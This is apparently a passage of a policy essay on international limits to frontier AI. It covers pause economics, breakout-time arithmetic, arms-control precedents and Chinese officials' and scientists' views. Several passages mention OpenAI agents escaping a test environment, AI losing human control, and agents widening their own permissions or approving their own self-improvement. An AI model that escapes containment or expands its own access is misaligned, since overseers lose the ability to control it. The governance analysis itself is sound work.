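Investors have more immediate reasons to dislike a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company had promised $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, which would cover about 9% of that amount. Revenue will have to keep growing for years to cover the rest, and that seems unlikely without better models.

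The business already runs on thin margins. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that expensive short-term computing turned Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) points to a tension between the company's finances and its views. Anthropic filed a draft prospectus on 1 June and three days later published *When AI builds itself*, arguing that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development.

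The chips would still have value under a narrow limit. Customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply, so the company could rent out or sell capacity it no longer used for research. Its profits would be less secure because of competition. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones in December. If the leaders slowed down and the followers caught up, customers would have less reason to pay a premium.

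That would be a loss for shareholders but a gain for customers, who would get similar models for less, so the whole fall in Anthropic's share price should not be counted as a loss to society. Shareholders' losses could still harm the wider economy, though. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, and that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. If a limit arrived without warning, investors' losses could lead to a recession. Governments could reduce this risk by announcing the terms well in advance and leaving sales to customers unrestricted.

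### The case against waiting

Opponents of delay care most about benefits that do not exist yet. Many growth models predict that output will rise by 20% a year or more once machines can do every task, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Three years of growth at 20% would make an economy 73% larger, compared with about 6% at an ordinary 2%, so a three-year delay would leave output almost 40% lower than it could have been by then. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, the loss would be far smaller. The gain they project grows by an average of 0.75 percentage points a year between 2040 and 2060, so a three-year delay would lower output by a little over 2% in a typical year of that period.

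Lives may matter more than output. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. With this comparison, one can calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be justified.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, or a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a limit would delay the launch by three years.

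Launching now gives each person an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. With the delay, a person lives about 2.9 years on average during the wait and has a 92.8% chance of surviving to the launch. If the risk has fallen to r by then, the expected total is 2.9 + 0.928 × (1 − r) × 1,400 years. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% to below about 14%.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

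| Assumptions | Risk after the delay must be below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.0% | 6.0 points |
| Ordinary medicine halves the death rate during the wait | 17.2% | 2.8 points |
| Superintelligence gives people 60 more years, not 1,400 | 19.0% | 1.0 point |
| Future generations count, with benefits lasting 10,000 years | 19.98% | 0.02 points |

In the last row, a successful launch benefits humanity for 10,000 years, and waiting removes only three of them. The assumption about whose lives count is decisive, since including later generations makes the required reduction about 250 times smaller. Bostrom deliberately leaves later generations out, and points to work from 2003 in which even very long delays could be justified for their sake. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 might hope to gain from a quick success, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent"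 in present circumstances. Anyone who thinks human extinction is bad partly because of the people who would never live should consider a three-year delay a small loss.

The second row matters for the design of a limit. Bostrom considers large falls in mortality unlikely before superintelligence, because new treatments need long trials, and halving the death rate within three years is certainly too optimistic. But any medical progress that continues under a limit makes waiting less harmful. This favors a narrow limit over a general pause, provided the narrow limit reduces the risk about as much.

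If the initial risk were below about 7%, no improvement in safety could justify a three-year wait under the first row's assumptions, because more people would die during the delay than the launch would be expected to kill. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*), so a typical researcher's estimate is close to that threshold.

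### How fast safety research works

The value of a delay depends on how much safety work reduces the risk during it. If research cut the remaining risk by 10% each year, a 20% risk would fall to 14.6% in three years, just short of the first row's requirement. If it halved the risk each year, the result would be 2.5%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the same sensitivity. With a 20% initial risk and no discounting of future years, the best delay is about eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year and 2.6 years if it halves each year. If safety improves by only 1% a year, no delay is worthwhile.

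Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what customers would lose if a company put safety research first. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, and uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that racing ahead from there carries a 75% risk of losing control. Under one policy, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for 7.5 months, then resumes development with a smaller share of that power for capability research. The risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. Over the first two years, they lose about half, because they get no service during the 7.5 months.

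If safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, the policy must be stricter, which loses 13% of five-year value and leaves customers with nothing for the first 30 months. Below 57%, no policy in the model can meet both its monthly limit on risk and its one-year limit on delay. These percentages rest on judgment because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. But they suggest that the loss could be modest over five years and still be politically unbearable in the first two.

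A narrow limit should burden customers less than either policy, because it could take computing power only from capability research. In a version of Gan's model where this happens for the first year, the risk falls to 15%. Customers keep their share of the chips but get every improvement a year late.

Bostrom prefers a later pause because researchers could learn most from the dangerous system itself. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Gan finds that an early pause is better unless safety research becomes much more productive with stronger models and its earlier lessons also become less useful. When both are true, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points compared with starting at once. A late pause also requires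 a company to refrain from using a finished superintelligence while rivals are close behind.

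## Competition up to the limit

Any limit would be harder to keep between close rivals, and a narrow limit would do little to widen the gap between them. It would forbid the last step to superintelligence or fully automated research but leave companies and governments free to compete on everything before it. A country that buys more chips can serve more customers, and can also run more research agents if it decides to break the agreement. Skilled staff, useful data and cheaper ways to run models also help with both.

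Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only financial and physical constraints. A narrow limit would add a legal constraint without removing the reasons to race. RAND, a US research organisation, models one of those reasons, which it calls a decisive economic advantage. In this model, a country with better AI uses it widely, reinvests the gains and pulls further ahead until its rivals can no longer catch up. Wide use and reinvestment would stay legal under a narrow limit, so a government that believes this account would have nearly as much reason to hurry as before.

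Competition for ordinary customers can also shorten the last step. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a blog post from mid-2026, describes OpenAI narrowing Anthropic's lead in coding agents with a rapid series of improvements to its tool, Codex. Both companies wanted programmers as customers, but coding agents also speed up AI research.

### Breakout time

An agreement is safe against cheating only if the breakout time, from permitted activity to the prohibited capability, is longer than the other side needs to notice and react:

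detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the other side is sure enough to act. Response time is how long the other side then needs to stop the violator or restart its own programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that great powers relying on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty would also need to detect and stop a dangerous project before it could gain a decisive advantage.

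If effective compute grows at a steady rate, breakout time follows from the size of the gap:

breakout time in months = 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(growth per year)

The gap is the effective compute that the prohibited capability needs, divided by what a party now has. Gan cites evidence that the computing used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If effective compute grew at that rate, a party that needed eight times as much would take 18 months to break out. Suppose both sides then build up legally until the gap is only 1.5 times. Breakout would then take about three and a half months. If research also runs twice as fast, so that a year brings two years' growth, both breakout times halve.

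| Gap to the prohibited capability | Breakout time at fourfold growth a year | Breakout time if research runs twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 18 months | 9 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 times | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |

If inspectors need four months to detect a violation and governments need three to respond, the gap must stay above about 2.2 times at the ordinary pace of research and above 5 times at the doubled pace. The doubled pace probably applies, because a party that broke a limit on automated research would presumably be using automation to speed up its research.

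These figures are probably too generous. They are based on fourfold total growth a year, but better algorithms add to the growth in computing. At the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example of a normal year, 18 months becomes about 11, and three and a half becomes about two.

The formula also assumes that a party has to acquire the extra computing, when it may already own it. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its chips to 20%. If it moved those chips back and used them for training, it would have 3.3 times as much computing for training almost at once. An eightfold gap would shrink to 2.4 times, and the remaining breakout time would fall from 18 months to under eight. Moving chips to serving customers slows research while the company complies, but it also leaves a large reserve that the company could use to break the agreement.

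If a rule limits how companies use their agents, the prohibited activity could start the same day someone decided to break the rule, because models already on sale do much of the work. For such a rule, what matters is how long the forbidden research would take to produce something the other side could no longer counter. Nobody has measured this, and estimates depend on whether automated research speeds up further automated research.

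### Losing time while everyone complies

The time available to respond can shrink even if neither side's models improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of those are left as the gap closes.

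Suppose both countries pause their capability research but keep buying chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began to cheat after one year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. A monitoring system that was fast enough when the agreement began could then be too slow, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed. Under a narrow limit, the countries' permitted models would also improve, so better models and more computing power would both reduce the time available to detect cheating.

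The follower's catch-up time differs somewhat from breakout time, because overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader's research is so much faster that it still reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after restarting. The shrinking window is therefore most worrying if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for example by allowing a devastating cyberattack.

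Gan also works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the main example, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough at the start, because getting caught leads to a race, which the follower likes less than the agreement. But 68% of any attempts would still succeed, and a government worried about extinction would be unlikely to accept that. As the window shrinks, the same deterrence requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. Gan chose the national payoffs behind these dates for illustration, so the dates don't indicate how long a real treaty would last. The finding that deterrence gets harder over time is more reliable, since it requires only that chips keep accumulating.

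A lead lasts less time when the follower has as much computing as the leader. Such a follower, relying wholly on its own research, would close the same six-month lag in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This complicates Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, while letting several companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities. Spreading capability should make it harder for anyone to dominate, but it would also put more parties in a position to pass the limit quickly.

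### Cruisers built to the limit

The navies of the 1920s show how a limit can become a target. One purpose of the Washington Naval Treaty, according to its preamble in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), was "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". It largely succeeded for battleships. According to a Kansas State University lecture, the American "stop now" proposal halted new construction and fixed the British, American and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3.

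Cruisers had a looser rule. Each could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but their number was not limited, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The navies then competed by building cruisers of almost exactly the maximum size. StMU Research Scholars, a student history site, writes that "the ceiling had become the floor". The first two American classes, the Pensacola and the Northampton, displaced just under 10,000 tons, and the Pensacola carried ten 8-inch guns. In 1930 the powers had to negotiate again in London, where they capped the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

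The closest parallel to breakout came later, with Japan's four Mogami-class cruisers. Japan built them with 6.1-inch guns, which put them in a less restricted category, but designed them to take 8-inch guns and swapped the turrets after leaving the treaty system. A company could similarly train and sell a legal coding agent while preparing software to run thousands of copies as a research department.

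In most other ways, warships were easier to limit than AI. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so the powers had time to react. Building large cruisers also did not bring a navy closer to building battleships, whereas a model just below an AI limit can help a company build one above it. The treaty did end an expensive race in battleships, and a narrow AI limit that did the same for superintelligence would be a success even if companies competed fiercely below it.

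### Warheads that nobody counted

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and it expressly allowed both sides to modernise. By 1975 the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, so the same number of launchers held 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried as many as ten.

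The agreement limited only what satellites could see, so both sides kept competing by adding warheads to each missile, which satellites could not easily detect. A limit on training compute would similarly leave developers free to compete through better algorithms and extra inference. The extra warheads also made a crisis more dangerous, because one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave each side more to gain from firing first. AI rivals waiting just below a limit would have a comparable reason to act first.

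SALT I did not cause this build-up, though. The United States had begun deploying multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, two years before the agreement, so the episode shows only that the agreement failed to stop a race already under way. Both countries also had far more than enough warheads to destroy each other, so adding another thousand did not cross a new threshold. A small gain in AI capability might cross one if it allowed research to run without people.

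The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. But warheads are physical objects, and negotiators could agree on how many to attribute to each type of missile. Agreeing on how much research ability to attribute to an AI model would be much harder.

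### Uranium enrichment

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries give up nuclear weapons but keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes access to nuclear power as compensation for giving up the weapons. The treaty does not limit how far these countries may enrich uranium, as long as they do it under inspection and for peaceful purposes.

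This lets a government legally get most of the way to a weapon. By the standard measure of enrichment work, turning natural uranium into 5% reactor fuel takes roughly three quarters of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%. Enriching it to 20% takes about nine tenths of that effort. A country can therefore build up centrifuges and enriched uranium under inspection, leaving only a short final effort to reach weapons grade.

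In 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and run far fewer centrifuges. This raised its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, uses the deal as a model for an AI pause and attributes the deal's collapse to political pressures largely unrelated to the breakout target. That is fair, but the collapse also shows how quickly a country can shorten its breakout time again when it keeps the equipment and the expertise.

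The essay argues that AI is harder to control because progress speeds up, whereas each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work as the last. That is true of quantity, but the last stages of enrichment are also the quickest. The more important difference is commercial. Most power reactors have no use for uranium above 5%, so Iran could accept a low ceiling without giving up electricity, whereas AI customers usually want the most capable model they can get, and the most useful coding agents are the ones closest to the limit. The Iran deal also restricted one country that had no bomb, while an AI agreement would have to bind two powers that already have large stocks of chips.

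NIPP (2026), a US think tank on defence policy, rejects these comparisons. It calls treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over computing power, chip factories and talent. That description of the contest is accurate, and it explains why a ceiling on finished systems would leave so much competition in place. Limits may still be possible, since governments can count chips and factories too, but limiting those inputs would probably affect the whole economy in a way that limiting cruisers did not.

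### Companies under a shared ceiling

Rivalry between companies could use up breakout time even if both governments wanted to preserve it. Axios calls the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because a company that slows down alone risks defeat. Companies can still pause briefly, as OpenAI did when, according to Altman, the July escape forced it to pause its model training. Staying behind for a year would hurt a company much more than a short pause.

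Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this rivalry matters. The model follows three companies from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They race through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing each may use for research. Each company gains customers and prestige from arriving early but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partway.

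Gan assumes the 18 months and sets the strength of the rivalry so that the companies choose to race that fast. The model therefore can't prove that they are racing, but it is more useful for comparing remedies. In September 2026 the leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan finds that the accord would leave the incentive to race unchanged. Even a rule that made every company devote a quarter of its computing to safety would reduce the modelled risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under the common rule on research.

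A ceiling's effect on the race would depend on how long companies expected it to last. If they thought it was permanent, they would have less reason to spend money on getting close to the limit, because there would be no prize for reaching superintelligence first. If they expected governments to lift it within a few years, the company closest to the limit would have a head start when they did. Companies would also keep competing for customers in the meantime. Most proposals are for temporary ceilings, which could therefore preserve much of the race.

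The prisoner's dilemma may not describe the companies' position at every level of danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share the risk of a disaster whenever capabilities get ahead of safety. When the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome, and when it is high enough, holding back is. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The model assumes that the firms judge the danger correctly, which is a strong assumption given how widely their own researchers disagree about it.

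Fudenberg and Koh also find that holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until they release a product. Prompt disclosure of unreleased models to a regulator would therefore help, without taking anything away from customers. It is one of the few ways to weaken the race without broadening a narrow limit.

### A buffer below the line

The most direct way to gain time is to make companies stop well short of the danger. *AI breakout time* proposes that a skilled, well-funded team should need at least two to three years to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones. A true breakout time of one year would be acceptable under this proposal, and the rest is a margin for error. At fourfold annual growth, a two-year gap means staying a factor of 16 below the dangerous level, and a three-year gap means a factor of 64. If a violator's research ran twice as fast,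 a three-year gap would require a factor of 4,096.

A buffer this large would cover products already on sale. The essay estimates that AI is only one or two years from full recursive self-improvement, and therefore favors destroying the parameters of at least GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1. Customers would lose the best products on the market, but a violator could still start from the best open-weight model. The essay estimates that those models are six to eight months behind, so the deletion could set a violator back by only about that long.

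MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends a low limit by comparing AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. MIRI admits that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. The uncertainty is a good reason to leave some buffer, but it doesn't determine how large the buffer should be.

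A lower limit also makes cheating harder to detect. MIRI points out that a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. Lowering the limit therefore lengthens breakout time but may also lengthen detection time, and negotiators should consider both before they agree to a lower limit.

### Caps on chips

A buffer measured in training compute offers little time if the chips for a much larger run are already installed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their draft, which lets countries keep their chips under monitoring. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, they might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring so that existing models could still be used, and they rely on strong verification and enforcement to compensate for the shorter time a country would need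 to exceed the limit.

A cap on installed chips would be less drastic. A violator would first have to build more capacity. A data centre large enough to hold hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. But xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, so a determined government might need only about four months, plus the time to obtain the chips.

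Negotiators could allow stronger models in exchange for tighter caps on chips. *AI breakout time* suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a certain cap on chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing only the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal to prevent runaway superintelligence, combines a hard cap on the total computation that goes into a model with a limit on the rate of computation. The rate limit sets a minimum time for any forbidden run. If reaching the cap takes a year at the permitted rate, a violator who obeys the rate limit needs ten years for a run ten times as large.

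Because chips are already scarce, a cap on them would raise prices or lengthen queues for customers such as hospitals and schools that have nothing to do with AI research. Governments could reduce this harm by exempting chips kept in small groups with slow links between them, since a violator would have to rewire the data centre before a large training run. But those small groups could still run research agents, so a cap with this exemption would protect a ban on large models much better than it would protect a limit on automated research.

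### Limits that tighten

Even a well-chosen buffer shrinks as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year, a permitted level that starts at 1/64 of that amount will be about 1/7 of it after two years. To keep the original ratio, the parties would have to lower the permitted level by a factor of nine over the same period.

*AI breakout time* goes further and proposes withdrawing models already in use. If somebody leaked a method that made algorithms 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order companies to delete their best permitted model and return to the one before it. If somebody released a forbidden open-weight model, the authority would cut the number of chips each company could own. The arithmetic behind both responses makes sense, but they would penalise businesses for a stranger's leak. A hospital could hardly build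 its records system around a model that might become illegal the next month, and a company could not easily borrow money to buy chips that it might have to give up.

Automatic, published reductions would be easier to plan for than sudden orders, though they could not respond to a surprise. But the further they pushed the limit below what companies could build, the more companies would gain by breaking it or persuading a government to leave. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* recommends considering what happens when a limit ends, and suggests raising it gradually instead of letting it expire all at once. That would avoid a sudden jump, but each increase would use up some of the breakout time the reductions were meant to protect, unless detection and response had become faster.

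## What Chinese officials, scientists and companies say

No buffer or cap on chips would last long if China stayed outside it, so negotiators need to know how people in China see the danger and how authoritative each statement is. Xi Jinping uses speeches to set a line that officials have to follow. Regulators use government guidelines to tell companies what they want from them. A minister's signed essay shows the priorities of one ministry, and an article in a Party journal shows at least what the Party is willing to print.

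Scientists can speak more freely. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prominent experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and sometimes repeat a message whether or not they believe it, but can largely say what they think where the leadership has not settled on a view. Logogram doubts that they are performing for foreigners, because most of the statements it cites come from Chinese-language platforms, many of them talks given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

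### Xi's speech and "human control"

Xi gave the official position on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, quotes Xi as wanting AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", so that it can run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. The commentator adds that AI needs both qualities, since it would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. The commentary lists biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and a wider gap in development as dangers, but does not list loss of control.

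*让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, groups Xi's proposals under four headings: open development, safety, respect for different cultures, and global governance. Under these proposals, AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity, kept safe by laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and countries should encourage open-source development. Xinhua's summary does not mention superintelligence or AI that improves itself.

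Stronger language followed within a week. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, Zhong Yan (钟, 2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on the *Qiushi* website, that something people had long feared had finally happened. Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk and retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that covers the Earth in paper clips because it has no other goal. Zhong blames American policy for following the market and neglecting safety, and criticises European rules for holding back innovation. Zhong insists that the answer is better governance that keeps AI "always under human control", rather than a refusal to develop it.

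Negotiators can use that phrase, because the same words appeared again in *Qiushi* itself in November. However, it could mean that somebody can switch a system off, that somebody has to approve each important step, or only that some responsible organisation owns the system. Only a requirement for approval would do much to restrain automated AI research, and its effect would depend on how carefully people applied it.

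China's AI Safety Governance Framework is more specific about what could go wrong, though it is technical guidance, not law. The first version, published in September 2024, listed the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The second, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Cowhig (2026), in *Preventing AI Doomsday?*, quotes a ChatGPT answer that describes the third version, dated 14 September 2026, as giving special attention to autonomous agents and robots. According to the same answer, a May 2026 government document on AI agents names "loss of control during operation" as a danger and calls for access controls, audits, tracing and safety tests.

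A chatbot's summary is poor evidence for the exact wording of a policy, but Chen and Gu (2026) also report, in the state-run Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, that the official guidelines on agents make safety and controllability a basic principle. Loss of control during operation is a much more ordinary problem than a machine taking power. It includes an agent deleting a customer's records by mistake, for which access controls and audits are sensible remedies. These measures could also help to enforce a limit on automated research, since inspectors would need records of what agents did, but they do not forbid that research.

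The Foreign Ministry has said little of substance. When Washington began to call all AI "super intelligence", the ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as adding that all parties could use the latest developments to "seek consensus". These polite remarks commit China to nothing. The new term could also confuse translators, because a joint promise to restrain "super intelligence" could cover a machine that surpasses all humans or an ordinary chatbot.

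### The minister who fears unrest

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, so Chen's essay of 13 September carries more weight than any commentary. It appeared the day after Amodei called for slower frontier AI development, but Chen raised different concerns. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen worries most that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, and next about cyberattacks that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reports that Chen sees an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power.

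Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, points out that the essay follows the official line closely. It invokes Xi's thinking on cyber power and reuses phrases from the July speech. Halter also notes that the heads of Chinese technology companies stayed quiet that September while their American counterparts called for a slowdown.

Chen's concerns provide little direct support for a narrow limit. A rule against superintelligence would not affect today's models, which can already produce deepfakes. One could argue from Chen's premises that a Party so anxious about political control should fear a machine that no official could control. But the same anxiety could lead the ministry to want the best models at home, for surveillance and defence, and to keep foreign inspectors away from them.

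### The "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The strongest warning appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, three days before Xi met President Trump. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026; byline Qing Yuan) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks to human survival could even arise.

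The warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing uses the paragraph to show that no country can manage AI's risks alone. Most of the article is about international governance. Qing complains that rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, that standards take years to negotiate, and that "certain countries" impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

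Qing describes technology as running ahead of governance and calls for faster governance, but not for slower development. This would include better tools for tracing security flaws, spotting deepfakes and detecting risks early. Qing also asks for safety red lines, without saying where they should be, and for enough room for industry to experiment, and rejects a single regulatory model for all countries. Qing recommends that governments build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, before they turn to harder ones, which would leave the threat to human survival until last.

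Readers disagree about what the sentence means. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The translation is also disputed. Qing wrote 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The usual Chinese term for Good's "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. On the looser reading, Qing was describing very rapid progress, which need not involve AI that builds better AI.

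The rest of the article makes the stronger translation more plausible. Qing describes AI as a technology that can "iterate" by itself, and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continual self-evolution, so older evaluation methods can't predict their limits. This suggests that Qing probably meant something close to an intelligence explosion, whatever the exact wording.

Its standing as policy is less clear. The byline gives no office, and the Party could easily disown one sentence. The journal, *Qiushi*, has also published an article with the opposite emphasis. In May, Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, repeated Xi's view that speeding up the development of new AI is a strategic question for the country (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). The simplest interpretation of both articles is that the Party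 now allows its writers to discuss extinction but still wants faster development. That changes what a Chinese official can say to an American one, but it is not yet a reason to expect China to accept a limit.

### Scientists who want limits

Two of China's best-known computer scientists have signed stronger texts than any official has. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, both signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence and the 2024 Beijing red lines, which would forbid AI to improve itself without human approval. The idea of a prohibition therefore has respected supporters in China, though the two signatures don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

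Zeng Yi, who directs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, has made the case most fully in Party and state media. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a conversation between the commentator Peng Fei and Zeng, appeared in January in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, and China Daily followed with an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng distinguishes artificial general intelligence, a tool that approaches or reaches human ability, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in everything and resemble a living being. Zeng says that current training methods based on human feedback would probably fail to control superintelligence, and that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety first.

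Zeng does not call for a permanent ban on superintelligence. He hopes it could develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of obeying outside rules. This would be hard to make a condition of a treaty, because no inspector could confirm that a rival's system had real empathy. Zeng also says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Chinese diplomats could use this to argue that the Americans should stop first, though it applies to China as well.

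Zeng was blunter in a July speech at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports Zeng as saying that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it.

Fang Binxing, an engineer known abroad for helping to build China's internet censorship system, has come closest to writing a narrow limit. *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), from the state-run site Guangming Online (光明网), covers a talk Fang gave on 20 November at a conference on large models. He proposed four rules, each of which permits something and forbids the next step.

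| AI may | AI may not |
|---|---|
| Plan by itself | Rewrite its own ultimate goals |
| Improve itself | Approve its own evolution |
| Use resources | Set up a self-expanding loop |
| Use tools | Widen its own permissions |

Fang thinks AI could be dangerous without being conscious, because an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle. Fang attributes this to reinforcement learning, which rewards results and can weaken the constraints on how an agent gets them. Many American safety researchers would find this explanation familiar.

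The rule about self-improvement has the same weakness as the Beijing red line, because one signature could approve any amount of automated research. The rule against self-expanding loops is a useful addition because it would stop agents from acquiring chips and using them to acquire more. But a company could still buy the chips for its agents without breaking the rules.

Other senior scientists prefer to strengthen safety without slowing capabilities. According to Logogram, Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. But in 2025 he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. Logogram notes that the academy has produced little safety research.

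Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should rise equally, so that a graph of one against the other forms a line at 45 degrees. If a regulator enforced this, developers would have to slow capability research whenever safety fell behind. But safety and capability have no common unit, so anyone could choose scales that put a company on the line. Zhou's laboratory produces some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

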